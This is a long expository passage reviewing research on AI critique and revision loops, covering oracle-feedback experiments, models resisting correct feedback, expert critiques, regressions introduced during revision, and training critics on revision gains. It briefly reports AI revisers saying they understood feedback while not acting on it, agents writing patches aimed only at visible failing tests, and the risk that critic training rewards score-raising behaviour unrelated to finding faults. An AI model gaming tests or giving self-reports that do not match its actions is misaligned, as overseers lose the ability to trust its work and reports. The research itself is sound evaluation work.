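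A correlation between critique length and revision gain would not show that longer critiques cause better revisions. The model may write longer critiques when it understands a page's code well, and it would probably also be better at fixing those pages. In that case, long critiques would accompany large gains even if the reviser ignored them. Critics trained in other ways showed a weaker link or no steady trend, which suggests that length isn't enough by itself, but this comparison has the same weakness. The researchers say they neither controlled nor randomised length, and they call the analysis descriptive rather than causal. A causal test would vary critique length while keeping the work, the reviser and the main advice the same.

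## Experiments with near-perfect, expert and wrong feedback

When a critique fails to improve the work, either the critique was poor or the reviser couldn't use it. Researchers can tell these causes apart by controlling the quality of the feedback. If the feedback is known to be good, most of the remaining failures come from the reviser. If the feedback is known to be wrong, a reviser that follows it accepts feedback too readily. Researchers usually get good feedback by letting the critic see the correct answer, and they call this oracle feedback.

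### Near-perfect feedback on wrong answers

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question and gave it feedback if the answer was wrong. The model then tried again, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, until it answered correctly or reached ten rounds.

There were nine tasks: competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA), two broad multiple-choice exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and in base 16. The revisers were three Llama models with 70 billion parameters or more and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

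- **Binary:** the reviser learns only that its answer is wrong.
- **Self-generated:** the reviser's own model sees the correct answer, and a worked solution where there is one, and explains the mistake.
- **Strong-model:** GPT-4.1 mini writes the explanation from the same information.

The researchers instructed the critic not to reveal the answer and replaced it with "[masked]" wherever it still appeared. This guards against the copying that probably inflated the results for human-annotated feedback in Lan and colleagues' study.

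Binary feedback is a useful control because it allows the same number of attempts and gives the same verdict as strong-model feedback, but no explanation. The Llama models scored 27 to 33 percentage points higher on AIME with strong-model feedback than with binary feedback, and 7 to 13 points higher on GPQA. The explanations therefore added a good deal to the verdict. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference on it is eight to ten problems per model.

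### How far the revisers fell short

Jiang and colleagues compare each model's final accuracy with a target accuracy, which they define as the accuracy of an ideal model that successfully used all the feedback it received. The paper gives no formula. A natural reading is that the target counts every problem as solvable except those where the feedback or the question was at fault. If A is the final accuracy and r is the share of remaining failures that the reviser is responsible for, then:

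target accuracy = A + r(1 − A)

Suppose a model has solved 80 of 100 problems after ten rounds. In 15 of the other 20, the feedback was sound and the reviser failed to use it. The target is then 95%, and the model is 15 points short.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below it on AIME, or roughly five to seven problems, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

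To find out why, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that the Claude models never solved. Two people labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time. The table leaves out the few problems with other causes, such as a badly formatted answer.

| Task | Resisted good feedback: Claude 3.7 | Resisted good feedback: Claude 3.7 Thinking | Poor feedback: Claude 3.7 | Poor feedback: Claude 3.7 Thinking |
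|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| GPQA | 100.0% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of these percentages describe very few problems; the 85.7% and 14.3% for GPQA are consistent with six and one out of seven. Even with near-perfect feedback, about a quarter to a third of the failures on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA came from the feedback itself, so access to the answer doesn't guarantee a good critique. On one question about a fire insurance policy, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly gave the reviser feedback to consider whether the insurer's duty depended on the premiums, when the correct answer was that it didn't.

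### Resistance or inability

"Resistance" suggests that the reviser could have followed the advice, but some of these revisers may have been unable to. At least some of the unsolved AIME problems were probably too hard for them. The prompt for o4-mini offered six categories, including one for problems too complicated for the model, but the published table has three, and the paper doesn't explain how the six fit into them.

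The base-16 task shows the difficulty most clearly. The feedback there included the partial products and hid only the final sum, yet no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, where the feedback hid the partial products too. They were evidently willing to use such feedback, and probably just couldn't do arithmetic reliably in base 16. (The critic's own errors in base 16 may also have contributed.)

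Feedback that hides the answer can also be too vague to act on. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, the model answered a multiple-choice question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat, citing the work of plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback was to look for the cereal that "was first targeted for increasing yields", but it included no facts that counted against wheat, and the model chose wheat again. Wheat is also a defensible answer, so the answer key may be wrong.

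Still, the feedback had marked wheat as wrong, so the model could have picked something else. On a question with four options, a reviser that never repeats a rejected answer will be right by the fourth attempt, even if it doesn't understand the feedback. The models often stuck to one or two options. The researchers tried to force a change by sampling 25 answers, discarding any that the model had already tried, and choosing at random from the rest. This raised accuracy but didn't close the gap.

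Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, only two were failed by all three. On AIME, it was five of 14. Most of the failures therefore weren't due to an impossible question or a wrong answer key, although another model may have succeeded because it made a different mistake or answered correctly on its first attempt.

The revisers' reports did not predict what they would do. When the researchers asked whether they understood the feedback, they said yes more than 95% of the time, and they said yes even more often when asked about updating their beliefs. In one geometry problem, the model had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama-4-Scout treated the region as a half-size rectangle and answered 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2. The feedback stated that the boundaries are generally slanted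 lines. The model agreed and described the slanted boundaries correctly, but answered 1/4 again. Researchers therefore have to measure uptake by looking at the revision.

### Confident answers and correction

The September 2025 revision of *Feedback Friction* reports that models resist correction most when they are confident. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence using semantic entropy, which is low when a model keeps giving answers with the same meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by final answer. If Pᵢ is the estimated probability of group i, the entropy is:

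H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

The entropy H is zero if all 50 answers agree and about 0.69 if the probability is split evenly between two answers. The researchers then divided the model's gain in accuracy by the share of answers that were initially wrong, which gives the fraction of the possible improvement the model achieved. This fraction rose from near zero at low entropy to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher entropy.

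The result is less informative than it sounds, because low entropy measured after the model has read the feedback is nearly the same thing as resistance to that feedback. According to the paper, the researchers sampled the 50 answers at that stage. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times with the feedback in view will almost certainly give it again on its next attempt.

Measuring confidence before the feedback would be a better test of whether it causes resistance. The paper's appendix includes such a measure, based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its first answer, but it predicted improvement poorly. On GPQA the gains were largest at moderate confidence, while on TriviaQA they showed no clear pattern. The researchers also found no consistent link between resistance and either the popularity of a question's subject or the number of reasoning steps. They say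 they have no definitive explanation of why models resist feedback.

### Newer models

Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 are now well behind the best models. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, June 2026) tests newer models in a similar loop, though mostly without oracle feedback. The study used 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and had each one act as both critic and reviser. The reviser had up to ten attempts, and a program checked each one. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved by the end.

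| Task | Retrying without feedback | With the model's own feedback | With the best critic for each reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Much of the improvement came from trying again, and the models' own feedback usually added little. The best critics added about 10 to 17 points over retrying without feedback. This estimate is slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best critic for each reviser after seeing the results, and the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

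As in the older experiment, most of the gain came early. The first retry accounted for 31% to 58% of it, and the first five attempts for 71% to 87%. The choice of reviser also mattered much more than the choice of critic, although this is partly expected, since some revisers were 100 times larger than others.

Models that are good at solving problems aren't always good at using feedback. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems at the first attempt than Gemma4-31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained more from feedback and finished ahead. A researcher who picks the best solver as the reviser may therefore not get the model that uses critiques best.

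Cupiał and colleagues also showed some of the Gemma critics the correct answer or solution. Whether this helped depended on the task and the model. Small critics tended to give the answer away, and a higher score then shows only that the reviser could copy it.

*Feedback Friction* has no condition in which the reviser tries again without any feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes one. A large and a small model revised 2,000 responses containing four types of artificial fault and 1,000 with more natural faults, both with and without feedback describing the problem. A judge then checked whether each revision had solved that problem. The table's last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the critique effect as a share of the problems left unsolved without feedback.

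| Responses | Reviser | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Critique effect | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial faults | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | +9.3 | 68% |
| Artificial faults | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | +35.2 | 61% |
| Natural | Large | 70% | 89% | +19 | 63% |
| Natural | Small | 26% | 53% | +27 | 36% |

The researchers conclude that small models benefit far more from feedback, which is true in percentage points. But the small model started with many more unsolved problems, and the large model fixed a larger share of its own. This was especially so on natural responses, where the small model still failed nearly half the time after being told what was wrong. The judge checked only for the problem described in the feedback, so these figures don't measure whether the revisions were better overall.

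### When the failed attempt encourages repetition

A reviser normally sees the original work along with the critique, and this may itself make it harder to change course. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied small models that act as agents, which means that they carry out tasks by calling pieces of software. When a call fails, the program running the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the record and asks the model to continue. He measured whether this makes the model less likely to repeat the call:

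corrective gain = log P(call before the failure) − log P(same call after the failure)

A positive gain means the record of a failure makes the model less likely to repeat it. The gain was negative for all six models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), both on simulated software calls and on Python program repair. With four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always wrote their most likely next word, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, although they had never written it before the failure.

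To test whether the harm arises because small models can't understand error messages, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. This separated the effect of having the call in the record from the further effect of learning that it failed. Having the call in the record accounted for 83% of the harm, which suggests the models were mostly copying text that was in front of them. The error message slightly discouraged repetition in program repair and slightly encouraged it in software calls.

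The remedies he tried fit this explanation. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failure from the record led to 2.6 times as many exact repetitions, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the mistake.

Gumaan made these failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument, so that every model faced the same test. A model's own failed call would start with a higher probability, so copying may add less to it. The models are also far smaller than the revisers in *Feedback Friction*. But those revisers saw up to ten rounds of their own wrong answers, and copying could explain some of their resistance to feedback. ECHO's guided retries, which left out the first attempt, would have avoided this problem. Researchers could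 test for copying by giving a reviser the same critique with and without the full text of the original answer.

### Critiques from human experts

Human experts are another source of good feedback. An early comparison of human and model critiques came from VISCO, a December 2024 benchmark for reasoning about images. Human critiques clearly improved the models' corrections, while model critiques helped less and sometimes did harm. Olausson and colleagues also found that human feedback led to more successful repairs of code.

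Experts' advice doesn't always lead to a better revision. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals on model-written answers to business questions. For each question, the professionals compared three answers, voted for the best one and suggested improvements. A model then revised the answers in two ways, one using a summary of the written critiques and the other using only the votes, from which the model had to work out what made the winner better.

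The researchers tested 50 questions on which the professionals had largely agreed. Another 100 professionals rated the winning original and its two revisions from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which.

| | Original | Revised from critiques | Revised from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Median rating | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Questions on which it had the highest mean | 18 | 22 | 10 |

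Both kinds of revision were significantly better than the original on average, but not significantly different from each other. The written critiques therefore added at most a little to what the model could infer from the votes. The votes are themselves expert feedback, and the model also saw the losing answers, so revision from the votes isn't a no-critique baseline. Without one, it is unclear how much expert feedback of either kind helped.

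Almost a third of the suggested improvements in the critiques were blank or no more than five words long. In the pilot, the professionals most often asked for clearer headings and for summaries or tables, and they asked for a shorter answer in only 6% of their evaluations. The revisions made from critiques mostly added these features. This worked well for a question about T-Mobile's profit margin, where the average rating rose from 5.7 to 8.3. It worked less well for a 1,643-word answer that digressed into corporate vision. The revision made from critiques kept much of the irrelevant material, while the one made from votes cut the answer to 478 words.

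The weakest originals gained up to four points, but those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessary restructuring, which made strong answers less specific. This is a form of over-application, in which the reviser applies general advice to work that doesn't need it.

Part of the decline is probably a statistical artefact. With only about ten ratings per question, some originals will have scored 9 or 10 by luck, and their revisions would tend to score lower even if the editing had changed nothing. The researchers report a correlation of −0.90 between an original's rating and its gain, but if the ratings before and after revision were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would still be about −0.71. The same noise makes it uncertain whether the original was really better on the 18 questions where it came out ahead, since three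 equally good versions would each win about 17 of the 50 by chance.

### Wrong critiques of right answers

Oracle experiments can't measure how often revisers abandon right answers, because they return only wrong answers for revision. For the same reason, accuracy in *Feedback Friction* can't fall from one round to the next. A reviser that followed every critique would do best on this test but would spoil good work whenever the critic was wrong, so some resistance is useful. The models' more confident first answers were also more often right, so keeping them would often be sensible if the critic were unreliable.

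Jiang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that misleading feedback can lead models astray. One of the papers they cite, *Can ChatGPT Defend Its Belief in Truth?* (2023), took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and argued for a wrong answer. ChatGPT often accepted the wrong answer, even when the arguments were poor. Later versions may be harder to sway, so the result is mainly useful as an example of how to run the test.

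Studies designed for other purposes offer only indirect evidence. In RealCritic, models changed many correct science solutions into incorrect ones, but they wrote the critiques themselves, so the errors could come from either the critique or the revision. The shuffled critiques in the WritingBench experiment did little damage, but a critique of an unrelated text is easy to dismiss. A plausible false objection, like the one about Bertie and Madeline, would be a harder test.

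A direct experiment would attach sound critiques to wrong answers and plausible but false ones to right answers, then count how often the reviser acts on each. Suppose the critic gives sound advice on a share h of the wrong answers and falsely condemns a share c of the right ones. The reviser follows sound advice at rate g and false advice at rate w. If following sound advice always fixes an answer, following false advice always breaks one, and the reviser makes no other changes, the fix rate is hg and the break rate is cw. With p again the share of answers that start out right, the earlier formula becomes:

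revision gain = (1 − p)hg − pcw

Two hypothetical critics each review 100 answers, 60 of which are right at the start. The careful critic gives sound advice on 90% of the wrong answers and marks 5% of the right ones as wrong. For the careless critic, these figures are 40% and 50%. The table shows the gain in right answers for each critic with three different revisers.

| Reviser | Follows sound advice | Follows false advice | Gain with careful critic | Gain with careless critic | Difference |
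|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | +29.7 | −12.6 | 42.3 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | +3.3 | −1.4 | 4.7 |
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | +32.1 | +11.4 | 20.7 |

With the compliant reviser, the careful critic looks excellent and the careless one looks harmful. With the stubborn reviser, which ignored both critics, the difference between them is less than five answers in 100 and could easily be chance. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this second result that the choice of critic hardly matters.

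A discerning reviser ignores most false objections, which makes a careless critic look better than it is. With this reviser, a critic that marks half of all right answers as wrong still gets a gain of 11.4. A compliant reviser is therefore better for identifying bad critics, while a discerning one is better for predicting what their critiques would do when used carefully. If researchers reported g and w alongside the gain, readers could tell whether two critics had similar gains because their critiques were similar or because the reviser largely ignored both.

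## Counts of new faults introduced during revision

A reviser can do everything a critic asks and still damage parts of the work the critic never mentioned. Suppose a judge checks a report on a town's flood defences against ten points it should cover, and the original covers six. The critic asks for three of the missing points: the cost of raising the river wall, the date of the last flood and the number of homes at risk. The reviser rewrites the report and adds all three, but drops the name of the agency that maintains the wall and a warning that the rainfall records stop in 2015.

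The report now covers 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 points, so the revision gain is 1. A reviser that added one point and kept everything else would get the same gain. Counting fixes and losses separately distinguishes the two revisers. The reviser here fixed three of the four missing points but lost two of the six that were already there, a break rate of 33%. The two losses are regressions, meaning faults in the revision that the original did not have. An engineer who needs the rainfall warning might well prefer the original.

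### Ways to count regressions

The usual way to count new faults in software is to re-run tests that passed before the change. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that researchers should report this result separately from whether the patch fixes the bug, because a patch can work in the tested case and break something elsewhere. The count can miss faults because a test can run a changed line of code without checking whether the output is still correct. Programming agents also struggle to choose relevant tests to re-run, according to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), and irrelevant tests may pass even when a patch has broken something.

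The rate can be a share of tests or a share of patches. *TDAD* (2026) defines both and prefers the share of tests, since a patch that breaks 322 tests is much worse than a patch that breaks one.

For a written report, a judge can check each required point and each cited fact before and after revision. The judge has to compare them one by one, because overall scores can hide losses. If sources support 40 of the 50 cited claims in the original and 20 of the 25 in the revision, both versions score 80%, but the revision has lost at least half of the original's supported claims.

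A third method is to compare the original and revised versions of passages that the critique did not mention. This needs no list of required points, but a change is not always a fault, since a reworded passage may be as good as the original. The count should also leave out deletions made at the critic's request, such as cuts to halve a report's length.

### Single answers that got worse

*CriticGen* trains small models to criticise an answer on one criterion, such as whether each step follows from the last, and then rewrite the answer. GPT-5 scored both versions on that criterion, and the researchers sorted the results into three groups. The held-out data contain 23,619 examples from mathematics and other reasoning problems.

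| Model | Improved | Unchanged | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGen (7 billion parameters) | 73.17% | 20.11% | 6.72% |
| The same model before training | 69.49% | 19.75% | 10.76% |
| Mistral-7B, the weakest tested | 56.71% | 15.87% | 27.42% |

An untrained model with 32 billion parameters degraded 4.32% of answers, fewer than CriticGen did. Each model wrote its own critiques and revisions, so the table doesn't show whether the critiques or the revisions caused the damage. The researchers deliberately collected answers of every quality from 0 to 5, so the rates could be higher on a set of mostly good answers.

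The bigger problem is that GPT-5 scored only the criticised criterion, although CriticGen generates an average of 8.4 criteria for each answer. In the flood example, GPT-5 would check whether the revision gives the cost of the wall and ignore the rest of the report. The 6.72% therefore counts only revisions that made the criticised fault worse and excludes damage to anything else.

In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, then criticised and corrected every solution in four successive rounds. The most common of the eight final answers became the model's answer.

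The researchers counted flips from wrong to right and from right to wrong, both for single solutions and for the majority answer. They plot the flip rates but do not give the values. For some models and rounds, correction broke more single solutions than it fixed. Majority answers after correction were still 4.5 to 12.5 points more accurate, averaged over five benchmarks, than a vote over eight uncorrected solutions, but they required much more computation.

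In one geometry problem, the correct angle was 28°, and five of the eight solutions ended with that answer. Another solution was right in the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth, and the critic missed the error. The vote still produced 28°, so this new error doesn't appear in the final accuracy. In one of the five successful solutions, the critic objected to the reasoning and proposed an equation that would make the angle −34°. The reviser ignored the equation and reached 28° again.

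The single-solution flip counts leave out some losses. At the start of each round, the model continues or rewrites its previous solution before the critic sees it. Bilal and colleagues compare the answers just before and just after the correction, so they don't count a right answer lost during the rewriting as a flip.

### Research reports that lose content

Long reports contain more good material that a revision can damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. The agents answered 266 questions, each with a list of criteria averaging 13 to 26 items, depending on the dataset. A model judge marked each criterion as absent, partly covered or fully covered.

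The agents then revised their reports in response to one of three messages: a request for one missing piece of content, a request for a change of format, or an instruction only to reflect on the report and revise it. The break rate is the share of covered criteria whose mark fell, including from full to partial coverage.

| Agent | Content requests carried out | Break rate: content request | Break rate: format request | Break rate: reflection only |
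|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents nearly always did what the user asked, but on all three datasets, four of the five produced reports that covered less after content requests, because the revisions made more criteria worse than they added. If a report covers 12 criteria, a successful request adds one, but at a break rate of 31%, nearly four of the 12 get worse.

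Some apparent losses could come from an inconsistent judge. Two of the researchers checked this by reviewing 30 criteria that the judge had marked as broken, and agreed with at least 95% of its marks on both versions of the reports. This is good evidence that most of the reported losses are real, but it doesn't show how many losses the judge missed.

After revision, reports from OpenAI's agent also had an average of 11.2 fewer citations and 7.0 fewer claims that their sources supported. When Sonar was told only to reflect, 68% of its reports contained no citations.

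For 75 of the questions, the researchers kept making content requests until each agent had written four versions. Agents still carried out about 90% of each new request, but they undid earlier fixes. By the fourth version, Sonar's reports satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far. A test that checks only the latest request would not detect that earlier fixes had been undone.

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts gains and losses separately. Three models wrote reports for 50 tasks with 1,998 criteria in total, then revised the reports once after a fixed request to reflect and once after a critique of their research. The critic was given the criteria that the report had failed, but was instructed to suggest where to look without repeating them.

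| Model | Gained, reflection only | Lost, reflection only | Gained with critique | Lost with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 174 | 112 | 393 | 126 |
| GPT-4.1 | 158 | 145 | 374 | 166 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 199 | 198 | 301 | 166 |

When DeepSeek's model only reflected, it gained 199 criteria and lost 198. Its overall score barely changed, so a researcher who saw only that score might have concluded that the model had not changed its reports.

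GPT-4.1 did worse in a second round of critiques, fixing 219 unmet criteria (27.2%) but breaking 281 met ones (23.6%). By the formula for accuracy after revision, those rates lower the score of any report that starts with more than about 54% of its criteria met, and GPT-4.1's reports started at about 60%. DeepSeek's model broke only 9.0% of met criteria and continued to improve.

When revising, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited web addresses and less than 2% of its five-word sequences, so it practically wrote a new report. DeepSeek's model kept 54% of its addresses and 27% of its sequences. Keeping more of the old text may have protected the content of DeepSeek's report, though three models are too few to be sure. Comparing wording can also be misleading, since GPT-4.1 replaced nearly all its text but still met about three quarters of the criteria it had met before.

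### Code changes that break working features

Studies of coding agents usually start from a request or a failed test rather than a written critique, but the regressions are similar. In *TensorBench* (2026), between 16.1% and 36.7% of the agents' patches broke at least one existing test. A higher success rate does not guarantee fewer regressions. Each new version of OpenAI's Codex solved more tasks than the last, but the share of its patches that broke a test rose from 28.1% to 36.7% before falling to 23.6%.

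*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on 140 software projects and examined 4,787 requests that failed. Regressions accounted for 27.8% of all failures and 44.0% of the first failures in each chain. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often requests caused regressions. In 1,251 cases the agent broke a test that protected existing behaviour, and in 1,111 of these the test covered a feature the agent had added for an earlier request in the same chain. The agents no longer had the earlier conversation and had never seen the tests.

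The kind of feedback may affect how often a revision introduces new faults. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) had an agent retry Python bugs it had failed to fix. Among the retries that fixed the bug, 3 of 54 broke other tests when the agent saw nothing of its failed attempt, compared with 3 of 67 when it saw a lesson drawn from the failure and 36 of 207 across three conditions that included a record of the attempt or a digest of its failing tests. The paper suggests that seeing the failing tests may encourage the agent to write a patch aimed only at those tests.

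A lesson is the closest of the four conditions to a critique, and it kept its advantage under a stricter count. When the researchers counted only retries that passed the full set of tests, the lesson still raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, while the gains under the other three conditions shrank to between 2.2 and 5.0, though all four estimates are compatible with no effect. Some of the broken tests are trivial. Many belong to Black, a program that formats code, and check that Black's own code is formatted correctly.

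### Who should bear the loss?

In the flood example, none of the critic's three requests required the reviser to delete anything, so the reviser caused the losses. The critic is responsible when following its advice causes the damage, for example when a false objection leads a reviser to abandon a right answer. The cause is often less obvious, as in RealCritic, where the models that changed right answers to wrong ones had written both the critique and the correction.

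Researchers can estimate how many losses a critique causes by subtracting the losses that the same reviser makes without one. In Sabharwal and colleagues' first round, critiques added 14 lost criteria for GPT-4.1-mini and 21 for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek's model lost 32 fewer with them. Critiques also added between 102 and 219 gains. The revisers would have caused most of the losses without critiques, much like the revisers that were too small and spoiled correct parts of answers while following sound critiques.

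Chen and colleagues' results are less favourable to the critic. Their agents broke about 31% of covered criteria after a content request and 13% after a request to reflect. Both studies tested LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini. Its break rate rose from 8.5% to 38.6% in one study but only from 12.9% to 14.5% in the other.

The scope of the feedback might explain the difference. Chen and colleagues asked for one missing item, whereas Sabharwal and colleagues' critiques covered two or three broad themes. An agent that starts from scratch may build the new report around whatever the critic mentioned. Chen and colleagues found lower break rates when a request named more missing items, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a critic could prevent some losses by also saying what the reviser should keep.

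Which new faults to count against a critic depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a critic to work with a particular reviser should count all of them, because they will all be in the finished work. If the score is meant to measure how well the critic understands the work, it should include only the faults that the critic's advice caused.

### Ways to prevent regressions

One remedy is to tell the reviser to make only local edits. Chen and colleagues tried two versions on the 75-question subset. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a list of specific edits, with an instruction not to rewrite the rest. In the second, a separate model with a search tool made the revision. The table gives the results for content requests.

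| Agent | Method | Break rate | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Ordinary revision | 29.6% | −3.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | List of edits | 16.1% | +2.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 |
| DR Tulu | Ordinary revision | 25.6% | +0.6 |
| DR Tulu | List of edits | 14.1% | +3.4 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 |

Changing the reviser cut the break rate by almost two thirds and turned a loss into a gain for OpenAI's agent, even though the requests asked for the same kind of content. This is strong evidence that careless revision causes much of the damage. But neither method reliably protected citations. For OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30.4 points with the separate reviser, versus 22.2 points with ordinary revision. Both methods also helped less with format requests, perhaps because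 structural changes are hard to make locally.

Information about what is at risk may prevent more new faults than a general instruction to be careful. In *TDAD*, agents working on 100 coding tasks broke 562 tests that had passed before. When they had an analysis of which parts of the code a change could affect, they broke 155, and the share of tests broken fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. With a test-first method but no such analysis, they broke 799. However, agents with the analysis fixed slightly fewer bugs and more often submitted no change.

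Another option is to let the reviser edit freely and undo the unnecessary changes afterwards. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined this for 6,724 successful patches. When the procedure used only the old tests to determine which edits could be undone, it removed 2,540 edits that the patches needed. Old tests can check that earlier behavior still works, but they don't check the new fix. A similar clean-up of a report would have to check both the original points and those the critic asked for.

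The simplest remedy is to keep the original whenever the revision scores lower. This would not have restored the original flood report, because its score rose from six to seven despite the two losses. It also leaves harmful revisions out of the measure. Suppose one critic's critiques improve 20 of 100 answers by a point each and leave the rest unchanged, while another's improve 20 by a point each and make 30 worse by a point each. Their total gains are +20 and −10. If the system restores the original in the 30 bad cases, both critics get +20.

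Keeping a revision only when it scores higher than the original hides the faults introduced by rejected revisions. This may not matter to someone who has a reliable judge and wants only the finished answers, but it matters a great deal if people will use the critiques on work they can't score, because they won't know which revisions to reject. With an unreliable judge, the rule also produces apparent gains even when revisions change nothing, because the higher of two noisy scores will on average exceed the first. Researchers who use this rule should therefore report the scores of all revisions, including the rejected ones.

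## Training critics on the improvement they produce

Researchers who can score a revision can also use that score to train the critic. Training tests the measure severely because it reinforces any critic behavior that raises the score, including behavior unrelated to finding faults.

### How the training works

Most of the methods repeat the same steps many times:

1. An author model answers a question.
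2. The critic writes several critiques of that one answer.
3. The reviser revises the answer with each critique, sometimes more than once.
4. An answer key, a set of tests or a model judge scores the revisions.
5. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that led to the better revisions, and less likely to write critiques like the rest.

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of a wrong answer, and the reviser makes eight attempts with each. The shares of attempts that succeed are 75%, 50%, 50% and 25%. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each score r into an advantage by comparing it with the others in the group:

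advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 50% and the standard deviation is 17.7 points, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the critic more likely to write the first critique and less likely to write the last.

The original answer's score and the no-critique baseline are the same for all four critiques, so subtracting either one would not change the advantages, and there is no need to run the baseline during training. However, the advantages only show how the critiques compare with each other. If all four critiques do harm, training still reinforces the least harmful one. The critic also learns nothing from an answer when all four critiques lead to equally good revisions.

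### Better revisions without better-liked critiques

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), which rewards a critique for its utility, the share of revisions that a judge prefers to the original answer. For each answer, a critic wrote four critiques, and the reviser made five revisions from each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared every revision with the original in both orders, giving ten comparisons per critique, with ties counting as half a win. A critique with seven wins, two ties and one loss has a utility of 0.8.

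RCO collects these data once and then trains the critic towards new probabilities, where U is the utility and β controls the strength of the push:

new probability of a critique ∝ old probability × exp(U/β)

If β were 0.5, for example, a critique with a utility of 0.8 would become 2.7 times as likely relative to one with a utility of 0.3.

The researchers trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on 2,500 new prompts covering dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. For comparison, they trained the same critics on critique preferences, where the Qwen judge picked the better of two critiques without seeing any revision. GPT-4 scored the revised answers from 1 to 10. The original answers averaged 5.25, and revising them without a critique raised the average to 5.97.

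| Critic | Untrained | Trained on critique preferences | Trained with RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6.08 | 6.16 | 6.49 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.17 | 6.08 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.33 | 6.07 | 6.62 |
| Auto-J-13B | 6.00 | 6.16 | 6.36 |
| UltraCM-13B | 5.83 | 6.06 | 6.29 |

RCO raised the critique effect of the LLaMA-3 critic from 0.36 to 0.65. UltraCM's critiques were slightly harmful before training (−0.14) and helpful afterwards (+0.32). The comparison with training on critique preferences is less controlled, because RCO used ten comparisons per critique and the other method used one choice per pair. But RCO also performed better when limited to two critiques per answer and one revision per critique.

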